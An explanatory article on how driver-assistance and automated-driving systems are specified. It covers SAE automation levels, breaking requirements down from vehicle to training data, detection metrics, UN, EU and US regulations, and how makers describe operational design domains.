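# How driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles are specified in practice

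## What a driving system's specification has to contain

A driving system is the hardware and software in a car that do some or all of the driving. Its specification is the full set of statements about what the system must do, under which conditions and how reliably. Engineers call each of these statements a requirement, and a requirement is of little use unless somebody can check it. "The car brakes in good time for pedestrians" is too vague to check. Engineers can more or less check "From 50 km/h on a dry road, the car stops short of a pedestrian who comes into view 25 metres ahead" with a dummy and a tape measure on a test track.

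How much the specification has to cover depends on what the human in the car still has to do, which the industry describes with a scale of six levels.

### Assistance and automation

The scale dates from January 2014. Its current version is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles.

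| Level | SAE's name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human does all the driving | A car with emergency braking and nothing more |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The system steers or controls speed; the human does the rest | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road throughout | BMW Highway Assistant |
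| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system drives within stated conditions; the human takes over on request | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system drives within stated conditions and needs no human to take over | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system drives wherever a human could | None as of early 2026, according to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* |

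The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times, while at Level 3 they may stop watching and need only respond when the system prompts them. Liu Fawang, an official at China's industry ministry, said in China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) that the driver alone is responsible at Levels 1 and 2, but that from Level 3 responsibility can fall on the driver, the car maker or the system's supplier. Engineers therefore distinguish driver-assistance systems (ADAS), which warn, brake or steer while a human remains responsible, from automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. A car with an ADS is called an automated vehicle.

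In J3016, a level belongs to the feature the driver has switched on, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next street. The level also describes the role the designers intended for the human, whatever the human actually does, so someone who ignores the road with Level 1 cruise control engaged is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it steps in only for a moment and does not drive on a sustained basis, although it is ordinarily considered driver assistance. In SAE International's *sae revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interviewee defends the scheme as a convention that could have been different but is at least coherent, which seems right. A level specifies how driving is divided between the human and the system, but not how well the system drives.

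BMW's Highway Assistant is a typical Level 2 product. BMW Group's *200 million kilometres of hands-free driving with the BMW Highway Assistant* (2026) describes how it holds the lane, speed and following distance on suitable stretches of motorway, hands-free and at up to 130 km/h. The driver remains responsible, so a good part of the design concerns the driver. A camera tracks their gaze, eyes and head movements, and the car prompts them to put their hands on the wheel before a motorway exit, for example. The latest version is approved under UN Regulation 171, the international rules for such systems.

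Waymo sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Anyone in Dallas has been able to hail one since 4 August 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service had reached 14 cities by early September. The specification for such a car cannot assign anything to a driver, so it has to cover every situation within the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is designed to work. It also has to cover what happens when the car cannot go on. The car should then reach a stable, stopped state, which engineers call the minimal risk condition.

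Level 3 falls between the two, and car makers' recent retreat from it gives some idea of what a system needs when the driver can stop paying attention. BMW offered Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series for around €6,000. It worked only up to 60 km/h, less than half the top speed of the hands-free Level 2 system, but it needed extra sensors and duplicate brakes, steering, power supply and control units so that no single fault could leave the car out of control. BMW has now dropped the option for lack of buyers, according to BMW Blog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Mercedes has paused its own version, which worked in clear daylight on certain highways in California and Nevada at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. In China, two Level 3 models run in official pilots that are closed to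 private buyers. One of them has backups for seven functions, from perception to braking, according to People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*.

### From sensors to brakes

Most driving systems, whatever their level of automation, developed from the same chain of processing steps. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five steps.

*Sensing* collects camera images, distances from lidar (a laser scanner), and distances and speeds from radar. *Perception* turns this raw data into a list of objects, in this case a pedestrian with a position and a speed. *Prediction* estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. *Planning* chooses a path and a speed for the car, here a hard stop. *Control* converts the plan into brake and steering commands.

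Learned components are most firmly established in perception. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network. Perception networks mostly learn from images in which people have marked the pedestrians, cars and lanes by hand. The use of learned components in the other steps varies by maker. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) note in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that any module may mix machine learning with conventional signal processing. According to Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025), Waymo uses a trained encoder to fuse camera, lidar and radar data over time, and also keeps explicit lists of objects and road features so that other software can run safety checks while the car drives. In 2024, Tesla replaced the whole chain, from camera to actuators, with a single network.

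The chain matters for specification because engineers can attach a requirement to each hand-over between steps. Errors also pass downstream at these hand-overs. If perception misreads a red light, planning can work flawlessly and still send the car into the junction.

### One requirement on its way down

Engineers write requirements at several levels: the vehicle, its subsystems (such as perception or braking), their components (such as a camera or a computer), the trained model, and the data used to develop the model. In the requirements breakdown, they turn requirements at one level into requirements at the next. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies about this work, most of them reached through the Swedish car industry. One said that engineers usually start with a top requirement,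 for example that the car must not collide with an object more than once in a billion hours. They then sketch an architecture that could meet this requirement and divide the architecture into smaller and smaller pieces, each with its own requirement.

Take "do not hit a pedestrian crossing ahead". As it stands nobody can meet it, for reasons of plain physics. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. Suppose half a second passes between the pedestrian coming into view and the brakes taking hold, which uses up 6.9 metres. If the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a fair figure for a dry road, stopping takes another

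13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres,

which makes 20.7 metres in all. A pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead will be hit at about 32 km/h by a system that does everything right. So the vehicle requirement needs conditions: a speed, a road surface, a distance at which the person becomes visible. With 25 metres the car has about four metres to spare.

Engineers then have to divide the half second among the parts of the system. Perception might get 0.3 seconds, planning 0.1 and the brakes 0.1. The camera must deliver enough detail for a small child to be recognisable at 25 metres. Nobody can promise that a trained neural network will find every pedestrian, so engineers instead specify how many it may miss.

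Suppose a test set of images contains 100 pedestrians. The network finds 90 of them and also reports 5 pedestrians where there are none. The 10 it missed are *false negatives*, and the 5 it reported wrongly are *false positives*. *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the network found, 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of its reports that were right, 90 out of 95, or about 95%. Developers can usually trade one for the other by changing the confidence score required for a report. A lower threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, which are dangerous because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be struck from behind.

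The practitioners whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed could not disclose their companies' targets for precision and recall, but they agreed that setting such targets is difficult. One wondered whether 100% recall would be good enough if precision were only 50%, which would mean one false detection for every real pedestrian. The scores also don't distinguish more dangerous misses from less dangerous ones. Recall is 90% whether the ten misses in 100 are ten distant people on the far pavement or one person directly ahead in ten consecutive images. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that perception modules may be tuned to detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. Designers seldom rely on a single detector. Another interviewee described running several algorithms on different sensors in parallel, so that they are very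 unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian and each can have an achievable requirement.

Written out, the pedestrian requirement might look like this. The figures are invented, but the form is realistic.

| Level | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | From 50 km/h on a dry road, stop short of a pedestrian who comes into view at 25 m | Drive at a moving dummy on a track |
| Subsystem (perception) | Report that pedestrian within 0.3 s | Replay recorded sensor data and time the output |
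| Component (camera) | Show a child one metre tall at 25 m with a height of at least 40 pixels | Measure on a test bench |
| Model | Recall of at least 99% and precision of at least 95% for pedestrians 40 pixels tall or more | Count hits, misses and phantoms on images kept out of training |
| Data | Mark every pedestrian 40 pixels tall or more, including at night and when partly hidden | Have a second person re-label a sample |

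The right-hand column is half of the V-model, the traditional plan for developing safety-critical products. Engineers write requirements down the left arm of the V, starting with the whole vehicle and ending with the smallest part. They build the parts at the bottom, then put them together up the right arm, testing each level against the requirements written for it, so that a camera is tested against the camera requirements. The two arms are connected by traceability, which means recording links from each requirement up to its reason and down to its implementation and tests. If the dummy falls over on the track, an engineer should be able to follow the links down to the part at fault.

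One interviewee in the same study rejected the traditional breakdown for automated driving, arguing that requirements cannot capture an automated vehicle's behaviour, and preferred to start with a rough set and learn the rest from road tests. Outright rejection is a minority position. Habibullah and colleagues concluded that practitioners do use the traditional breakdown, and that it works up to a point but becomes particularly difficult for learned components.

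### Two ways to hit the pedestrian

Passing every test in the V shows that the car meets its specification, but not that the specification is good. In the pedestrian example, the car could fail to meet its specification, or the specification itself could be flawed.

Suppose first that the road is dry and the person comes into view at 25 metres, but the network does not detect them until the car is 12 metres away. The car hits the person at just under 30 km/h. The specification was right and the system did not meet it. The engineers have to find out why, and then perhaps retrain the network or add a second detector.

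Now suppose that it is raining and the tyres can slow the car by only 4 m/s², so stopping takes 31 metres. The camera delivers its 40 pixels, perception reports within 0.3 seconds, and the brakes do all that the road allows. Every part meets its requirement, but the car still hits the person at about 25 km/h. Retraining the network would not help, because the fault is in a requirement written for a dry road. The specification has to require detecting pedestrians from further away, require driving more slowly in the wet, or exclude rain from the ODD.

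The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend and what their specification contains. In the rain example, the gap was easy to find because the specification listed a dry road as a condition, so someone could ask about wet ones. Gaps are harder to find when they come from assumptions that nobody thought to write down. Either kind can cause a crash without any part failing. Unsafe behaviour that occurs because the design or its specification was inadequate for the situation is called a functional insufficiency. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults.

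### Who writes what

No single organisation writes all five levels, and regulators mostly write requirements for the whole vehicle. The American brake standard for cars, FMVSS No. 135, sets stopping distances and has also required a foot pedal, which made sense in 1995 but serves no purpose in a car without a driver. In June 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed to drop the pedal requirement for such cars and to measure stopping distance from the moment the driving system transmits its electronic braking command, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. In the example above, measurement would start after perception and planning have finished, so the brake rule covers the last 15 metres or so, and other requirements cover detecting the pedestrian.

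Standards bodies such as SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supply the shared vocabulary and the methods for analysing hazards. The carmaker sets the figures for a particular car, decides what the product should do, chooses the architecture and divides the work among suppliers. Mercedes bought the lidar for its Level 3 system from Luminar and builds its newer Level 2 system on an Nvidia computing platform. With each such purchase, part of the specification becomes the terms of a contract. Mercedes ended its deal with Luminar because the supplier had not met the terms, and so lost a sensor that the Level 3 system relied on.

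Requirements eventually reach the labelling firms, whose staff mark the pedestrians in the training images. One interviewee told Habibullah and colleagues that some clients give these firms precise, well-written accuracy requirements, then send images from which nobody could meet them. The trouble often begins earlier in the chain. An engineer who works on system requirements said that one can estimate roughly how accurate a function must be, but not how precisely someone must draw the box around a pedestrian, because that depends on how the software works. So the requirement goes to the developers, who translate it again for the people supplying the data, and in the engineer's experience information is easily lost in the process.

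## What regulators require, from emergency braking to driverless cars

Rules for automatic emergency braking, like the pedestrian example above, specify a speed, a target and a permitted result. Rules for a car with nobody at the wheel are less exact, and mostly require the maker to analyse hazards, argue that the car is safe and monitor how it does on the road. How exact a rule is seems to depend more on the variety of situations the system has to handle than on how much of the driving it does. The UN rule for Level 3 lane keeping, for example, is more exact than the UN rule for Level 2 assistance, even though a Level 3 system does more of the driving.

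### Emergency braking

Under UN Regulation 152, the international rule for cars and vans, a car that approaches a stationary car at up to 40 km/h on a dry road must stop without touching it. From 60 km/h, the highest speed in the tests, it may still hit the target, but at no more than 35 km/h. The regulation sets similar limits for a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing at 5 km/h. Laboratories determine whether a car passes by measurement, so two of them should get the same result.

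The American standard, FMVSS No. 127, is stricter. As NHTSA issued it in 2024, it requires the car to avoid a stopped vehicle altogether, from up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing and from up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too gently. The pedestrian tests take place in the dark as well as in daylight. NHTSA set September 2029 as the date for new cars to comply, and the carmakers' trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025. A broader clause requires the brakes to come on automatically at up to 145 km/h when a crash with the vehicle ahead is imminent. It doesn't specify how much speed the car must lose, so the standard sets exact performance requirements only for the track tests.

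In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary cars on motorways at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Three people died. NHTSA's investigators reported in January 2025 that the system had trouble detecting stationary vehicles in some conditions, including poor light. They also reported that Ford had designed it not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) and above, because false detections become more likely at the long distances involved. Ford had accepted more missed detections in exchange for fewer false ones, trading recall for precision. A car with this design could still pass every test in Regulation 152, because those tests stop at 60 km/h.

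### Assistance with a supervising driver

Level 2 systems have their own international rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations apply well beyond Europe. UNECE's older steering rule set specific requirements for each use, and new products kept falling outside them, so Regulation 171 is deliberately more general.

The strictness of a requirement depends on its verb. "The system shall" means the car must do something in every relevant test. "The system shall aim to" means the car should generally do it, although circumstances may prevent it. "The system shall be designed to" is for behaviour that an inspector can check more easily by studying the design than by driving the car. Under the requirement about crashes, a system that detects a risk of collision "shall aim to" avoid the collision or make it less severe.

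The figures the regulation does give mostly concern steering and comfort. The manufacturer states the maximum sideways acceleration at which the car will hold its lane, which may not exceed 3 m/s² for a passenger car. The rate at which that acceleration changes, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³. Neither figure sets a standard for avoiding collisions. The firm protection comes from another clause, which requires every car with a Level 2 system to have automatic emergency braking as well and forbids the Level 2 system from suppressing it. The exact emergency-braking rule therefore still applies as a minimum alongside the looser Level 2 rule, but that minimum is low for a system like BMW's, which steers at up to 130 km/h.

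Beyond the minimum requirements, much depends on what the maker declares. The maker must describe the system's boundaries, the conditions within which it is designed to assist. If the system cannot detect some of these boundaries, the maker must document this and satisfy the approval authority that it does not affect safe operation. This documentation would presumably cover a cruise control that, above a certain speed, ignores stationary cars.

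The driver is supposed to handle the rest. UNECE accepts, for example, that a system may not manage every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver to compensate. But in the same introduction, UNECE warns that drivers supervise less as systems improve, and that current monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but not a wandering mind. This is a weakness, because the vague requirements are tolerable only if the driver is paying attention.

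### Lane keeping without supervision

UN Regulation 157 lets the driver stop watching the road and specifies how far the car must stay behind the vehicle in front. It dates from 2020 and at first covered only motorway-type roads at up to 60 km/h, although the UN later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The original text, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, contains a table of minimum following distances. At 20 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.2 seconds, or 6.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. At 60 km/h, the minimum is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. Engineers interpolate for speeds in between.

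The regulators could be this exact because few kinds of event occur in a motorway queue. The car ahead brakes or another vehicle cuts in, and there are no cyclists or oncoming traffic. A committee can list the important events and attach numbers to them. For conditions not on the list, the regulation requires the car to minimise risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. Six years after Regulation 157, that standard became the central requirement of the global rules for driverless cars.

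### The EU's driverless rules

The EU has its own law on driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. Manufacturers must show that these vehicles are free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD).

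A driverless shuttle therefore has to be compared with a human-driven vehicle doing similar work, so the standard rises if human driving gets safer. It is less clear which drivers should set that standard. The definition refers only to a manually driven vehicle, and some of those have tired or drunk drivers. Elsewhere, the regulation requires the maker to consider data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles when it sets its acceptance criteria, the levels of risk or performance at which the system counts as safe enough. A fleet could be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. The regulation requires the comparison both overall and for each safety-relevant scenario, so a maker cannot offset extra pedestrian collisions with fewer rear-end crashes.

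So far this fits the idea that rules become vaguer as systems take over. But the same regulation is very exact about particular manoeuvres, such as another vehicle cutting in. Its measure is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. At the moment the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane, the driverless vehicle must be able to avoid a crash if the time to collision is above

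closing speed ÷ (2 × deceleration) + 0.1 s + half the time the brakes take to build up.

With a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), an assumed deceleration of 6 m/s² and a build-up of 0.3 seconds, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If passengers are standing or unbelted, the regulation assumes a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s², because hard braking would throw them about. This more than doubles the threshold.

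| Closing speed | Passengers seated and belted | Passengers standing or unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (3.9 m) | 1.32 s (7.3 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s (13.1 m) | 2.47 s (27.4 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27.3 m) | 3.63 s (60.5 m) |

If someone cuts in later than this, the regulation no longer assumes that the vehicle can avoid the crash. The other road user must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The thresholds apply "independently of environmental conditions", but no vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² on ice, and the car in the rain example above reached only 4 m/s². Taken literally, the clause means that the maker has to keep the vehicle off roads where it cannot brake at 6 m/s².

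The pedestrian requirements are stricter than those for emergency braking. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, whereas Regulation 152 allows an impact from that speed. If a pedestrian steps out from behind something, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The regulation doesn't specify how far ahead the pedestrian appears, although it refers to the tests of Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, as guidance. Whether a car can meet the requirement depends on that distance. The car in the earlier example, doing 50 km/h when someone appeared 15 metres ahead, hit them at about 32 km/h and would narrowly fail, while every car would fail if the person appeared 5 metres ahead.

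All these figures are defaults. A maker may depart from them if it documents its own metrics and assumptions, shows that they leave the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in service. The maker also chooses the ODD and defines the acceptance criteria. A footnote gives an indicative rate of deaths per hour of operation, but it too allows other metrics. Unlike these EU defaults, the requirements in Regulation 171 are binding, but they are often inexact.

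### The smallest relevant object

In March 2026 the EU added an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its owner. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows such cars to be approved for production in unlimited numbers. Previously, driverless vehicles came under a scheme that allowed at most 1,500 registrations per type each year.

Car parks are among the simplest places to drive, and the annex sets the strictest requirement of any rule discussed here. The car must avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The maker chooses the car's speed, which must never exceed 30 km/h. The tests, however, depend on the "smallest relevant object", which the annex defines as the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the parking system "is able to detect and react to". The maker specifies both this object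 and the safety distance the car keeps from things around it.

This is close to circular, since what the system can detect determines what the test requires it to detect. Suppose a maker declares that the smallest object its system can detect is a child one metre tall. Testers then place an object of that size in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop each time. The test need not include a crawling toddler. The duty to avoid all collisions still covers the toddler. The approval authority also sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios, so an alert official could reject an implausibly large "smallest" object. But the definition could easily have specified a height in centimetres, and it doesn't.

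### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two nearly identical sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Its members are expected to start adopting some or all of the text into national law, but may decide that they cannot and give notice of why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

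The central principle is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) summarises it. The maker has to supply most of the substance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists its main duties:

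- run an audited safety management system, meaning the company's processes for handling safety from design until the cars leave service
- show that its simulations and other test environments are credible
- demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, which it does in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence
- monitor the cars in service and report on their performance
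- fit a data recorder for safety-relevant events.

In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the working group behind the rules, told the forum that, in a change of approach, the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records the session. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, likewise found no single clear-cut performance metric in the draft.

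The working group has been preparing a guidance document to help makers and authorities interpret what it means to drive as well as a competent and careful human, but the guidance will not set a numerical standard. A July 2026 amendment, outlined in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the competent and careful driver a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Makers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. They may model a reference driver, compare behaviour in some other way or combine several methods, and the guidance does not presume that any of these is better. A separate proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add that the guidance's examples are neither exhaustive nor compulsory.

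Authorities may also have to apply Regulation 185 for about two months without agreed guidance on what it means. The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do, which would take 13 of the 62 parties. The guidance went to the forum for discussion in November and could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The global technical regulation needed no waiting period, according to All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but it affects carmakers only through national law.

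Drafters are still finding gaps in the text. The papers from an October 2026 session in Sydney, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, include a British one that identifies requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a system starts handing control back to the human. They proposed several fixes, including warnings that grow stronger if the human fails to respond.

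General requirements depend on definitions, and somebody has to decide what each one covers. In May the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that "other road user" should include animals, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The experts postponed the question. The group that will revise both regulations first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

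### China, Britain and the United States

China is basing its mandatory national rules on the global text. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the rules would contain additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This suggests that a country can keep the global framework's structure and make its requirements more exact.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Before the Act, a joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission for England and Wales considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average human driver. Some of the people consulted thought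 all three were too low. Another concern was that "competent and careful" is hard to measure without further definition.

In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. This works tolerably well for a standard like No. 127, because anyone can repeat the test. But no federal standard specifies how well an automated driving system must drive. NHTSA has voluntary guidance on this, which it is now updating. According to papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year and may lead to chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The contrast is sharper than in Europe, because at federal level there are binding figures for emergency braking but mostly advice for the makers of driverless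 cars.

### Goals or tests

The case for writing goals instead of tests is largely that tests become outdated. The American requirement for a brake pedal is one example. The UN forum also had to amend roughly 90 existing regulations alongside the new ones so that they would still work for vehicles with an automated driving system, including those without controls for a driver, according to UN News. A rule that stated only the goal would have needed fewer changes. Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the new rules as neutral about both technology and use. This neutrality is useful because the same text has to cover a taxi in Tokyo and a lorry on a German motorway. No committee could list every event those vehicles will meet, though one could do so for a motorway queue.

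The objection is that the maker ends up setting its own standard. It chooses the operating conditions, the acceptance criteria, the meaning of a competent driver and the size of the child in the car park scenario. Outsiders cannot easily check these choices. Under the EU's 2022 regulation, the maker keeps the hazard analysis and validation results and has to open them only for official inspection. The authority then makes spot checks to establish that the maker's safety argument is understandable, logical and implemented. Two makers could define competence differently and both win approval. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because a car approved by the most lenient authority can be sold in every country that applies the regulation. The main safeguard is monitoring in service, which should eventually expose bad assumptions, but only once the cars are in public use. *First UN Global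 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, seems about right in calling the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

The EU's cut-in thresholds are a reasonable compromise because they set public figures that apply unless the maker can justify others. They at least give an official something to compare the maker's figures with, unlike the phrase "competent and careful". BlueCruise illustrates why officials need that help. Ford deliberately chose how the system would treat stationary cars at motorway speeds. A goal-based rule would have required the company to write down and defend that decision, which is an improvement on a test run only at lower speeds. Whether the rule would have changed the car depends on whether the official who read the defence knew enough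 to object.

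## Describing the operating conditions and the traffic scenarios

Regulators mostly let the maker choose a system's operational design domain (ODD), so the maker's description of it matters a good deal. "Motorways in good weather" gives a buyer a rough idea, but it is too vague for a test engineer to identify the limits or for a car to check whether it is within them while driving. Engineers therefore describe the ODD with standard lists of attributes and, where they can, measurable limits. They then work out which traffic situations, or scenarios, the system has to handle within those limits.

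### An ODD for a motorway system

The main list of attributes is ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) wrote mostly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It has three branches. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as the type of road, its surface and any road works. Environmental conditions include weather, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car's own speed.

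Much of this comes from PAS 1883, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI). *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) divides the branches very finely. A road surface, for example, may be icy, wet, flooded, snowy, under standing water, contaminated by something like oil or leaves, or prone to mirages, which can affect sensors. Anyone who names only a higher category must comply with everything below it, so a maker who accepts "temporary road structures" without further detail also accepts road works, construction detours and refuse collection. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) replaced this list with a guide to applying the ISO standard.

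A list of attributes is still only a vocabulary. In April 2025 ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers, released OpenODD 1.0.0, a common format that lets software read an ODD. Engineers can write it in spreadsheets or in YAML, a plain-text layout for structured data. An invented ODD for a motorway system might look like this in simplified YAML:

```
motorway_pilot:
  INCLUDE_AND:
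    road_type: motorway
    own_speed: <= 110 km/h
    rainfall: <= 7.6 mm/h            # mean over one minute
    lane_markings_visible: >= 60 m   # ahead, on both sides
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    road_works: true
    standing_water: true
```

All four conditions in the first group must hold, and neither condition in the second group may hold. The example doesn't mention snow, so whether snow is allowed depends on the default. In an earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM distinguished a permissive default, under which anything unmentioned is allowed, from a restrictive one, under which it is not. The restrictive default is safer in theory because it also excludes conditions that nobody thought of. But nobody will have built a detector for those conditions, so the system may not recognize them when they occur.

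Software can check such a file for some kinds of mistake. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates YAML into logical formulas, and a solver then determines whether the ODD contradicts itself and whether a given situation falls inside it. The paper's example is a parking assistant that works on a curve if the parking area is longer than 12 metres. It excludes surfaces with snow or puddles if the location is on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane. Given a 13-metre area on a snowy shoulder, the solver correctly places the car outside its ODD. The same file would allow the car to park in snow anywhere else, because the exclusion applies only when both the surface and the location conditions are met. If the engineers didn't intend this, the solver won't detect the mistake, because the file is consistent.

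An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed to operate in. ISO has a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions in the place where the system will be used. In an example from ASAM, a city has fog, snow, cyclists and dense traffic, and a car's ODD covers none of them, so the car is not allowed to drive itself there. The city's traffic also moves at up to 60 km/h, while the car's limit is 50 km/h, but this difference is acceptable as long as the car can cope with faster traffic around it.

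### Detecting the edge

Each limit in the motorway example also requires the car to detect when it is about to cross that limit. Some of these detection requirements are much harder to meet than others.

| Limit | What the car has to detect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Its position on a map | The map may be out of date |
| Speed | Its own speed | Hardly any |
| Rainfall | Millimetres per hour | Few cars can measure this directly |
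| Lane markings | Paint 60 m ahead | The camera that needs the paint also judges whether it is there |
| No road works | Cones, signs, closed lanes | Layouts vary and change overnight |
| No standing water | Water, and probably its depth | The surface hides the depth |

PAS 1883 requires the system to monitor itself and the attributes of its ODD. If conditions are about to change or have moved too far outside the limits, the system may ask a Level 3 driver to take over, continue in a reduced mode, or bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Under the ISO standard, the design should also include fallback manoeuvres for leaving the ODD. Neither document sets detailed monitoring requirements, so the manufacturer has to write them.

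Timing is a large part of planning for when a system leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Suppose the ODD requires lane markings and the car is travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres a second. If the markings are visible for 60 metres ahead, the system gets about two seconds' notice that they are ending. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, the car travels 306 metres in that time, 246 of them without markings. The engineers must either get earlier warning from a map or specify how the system drives for about eight seconds outside its ODD.

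The rain limit has a similar problem. If the car drives out of dry air into rain of 15.2 mm/h, twice the limit, the one-minute mean takes 30 seconds to reach 7.6 mm/h, and the car travels another 917 metres in that time. A shorter averaging period would react faster, but spray from a single lorry might trigger a handover. Engineers also have to decide how long a breach of a limit must last before it counts, since markings often disappear for a few metres. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), which proposes a mathematical definition of the ODD, leaves such time intervals to future work.

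### "Heavy rain"

PAS 1883 suggests calling rain heavy between 7.6 and 50 mm/h, but lets users choose other bands. A syntax example in ASAM's concept paper defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm. Rain of 6 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm is heavy in the ASAM example but moderate under the bands suggested in PAS 1883, while rain of 10 mm/h with drops smaller than 1 mm is heavy only under the PAS 1883 bands. If a carmaker and its supplier agreed only on "no heavy rain", they could build to different limits and both comply with the agreement.

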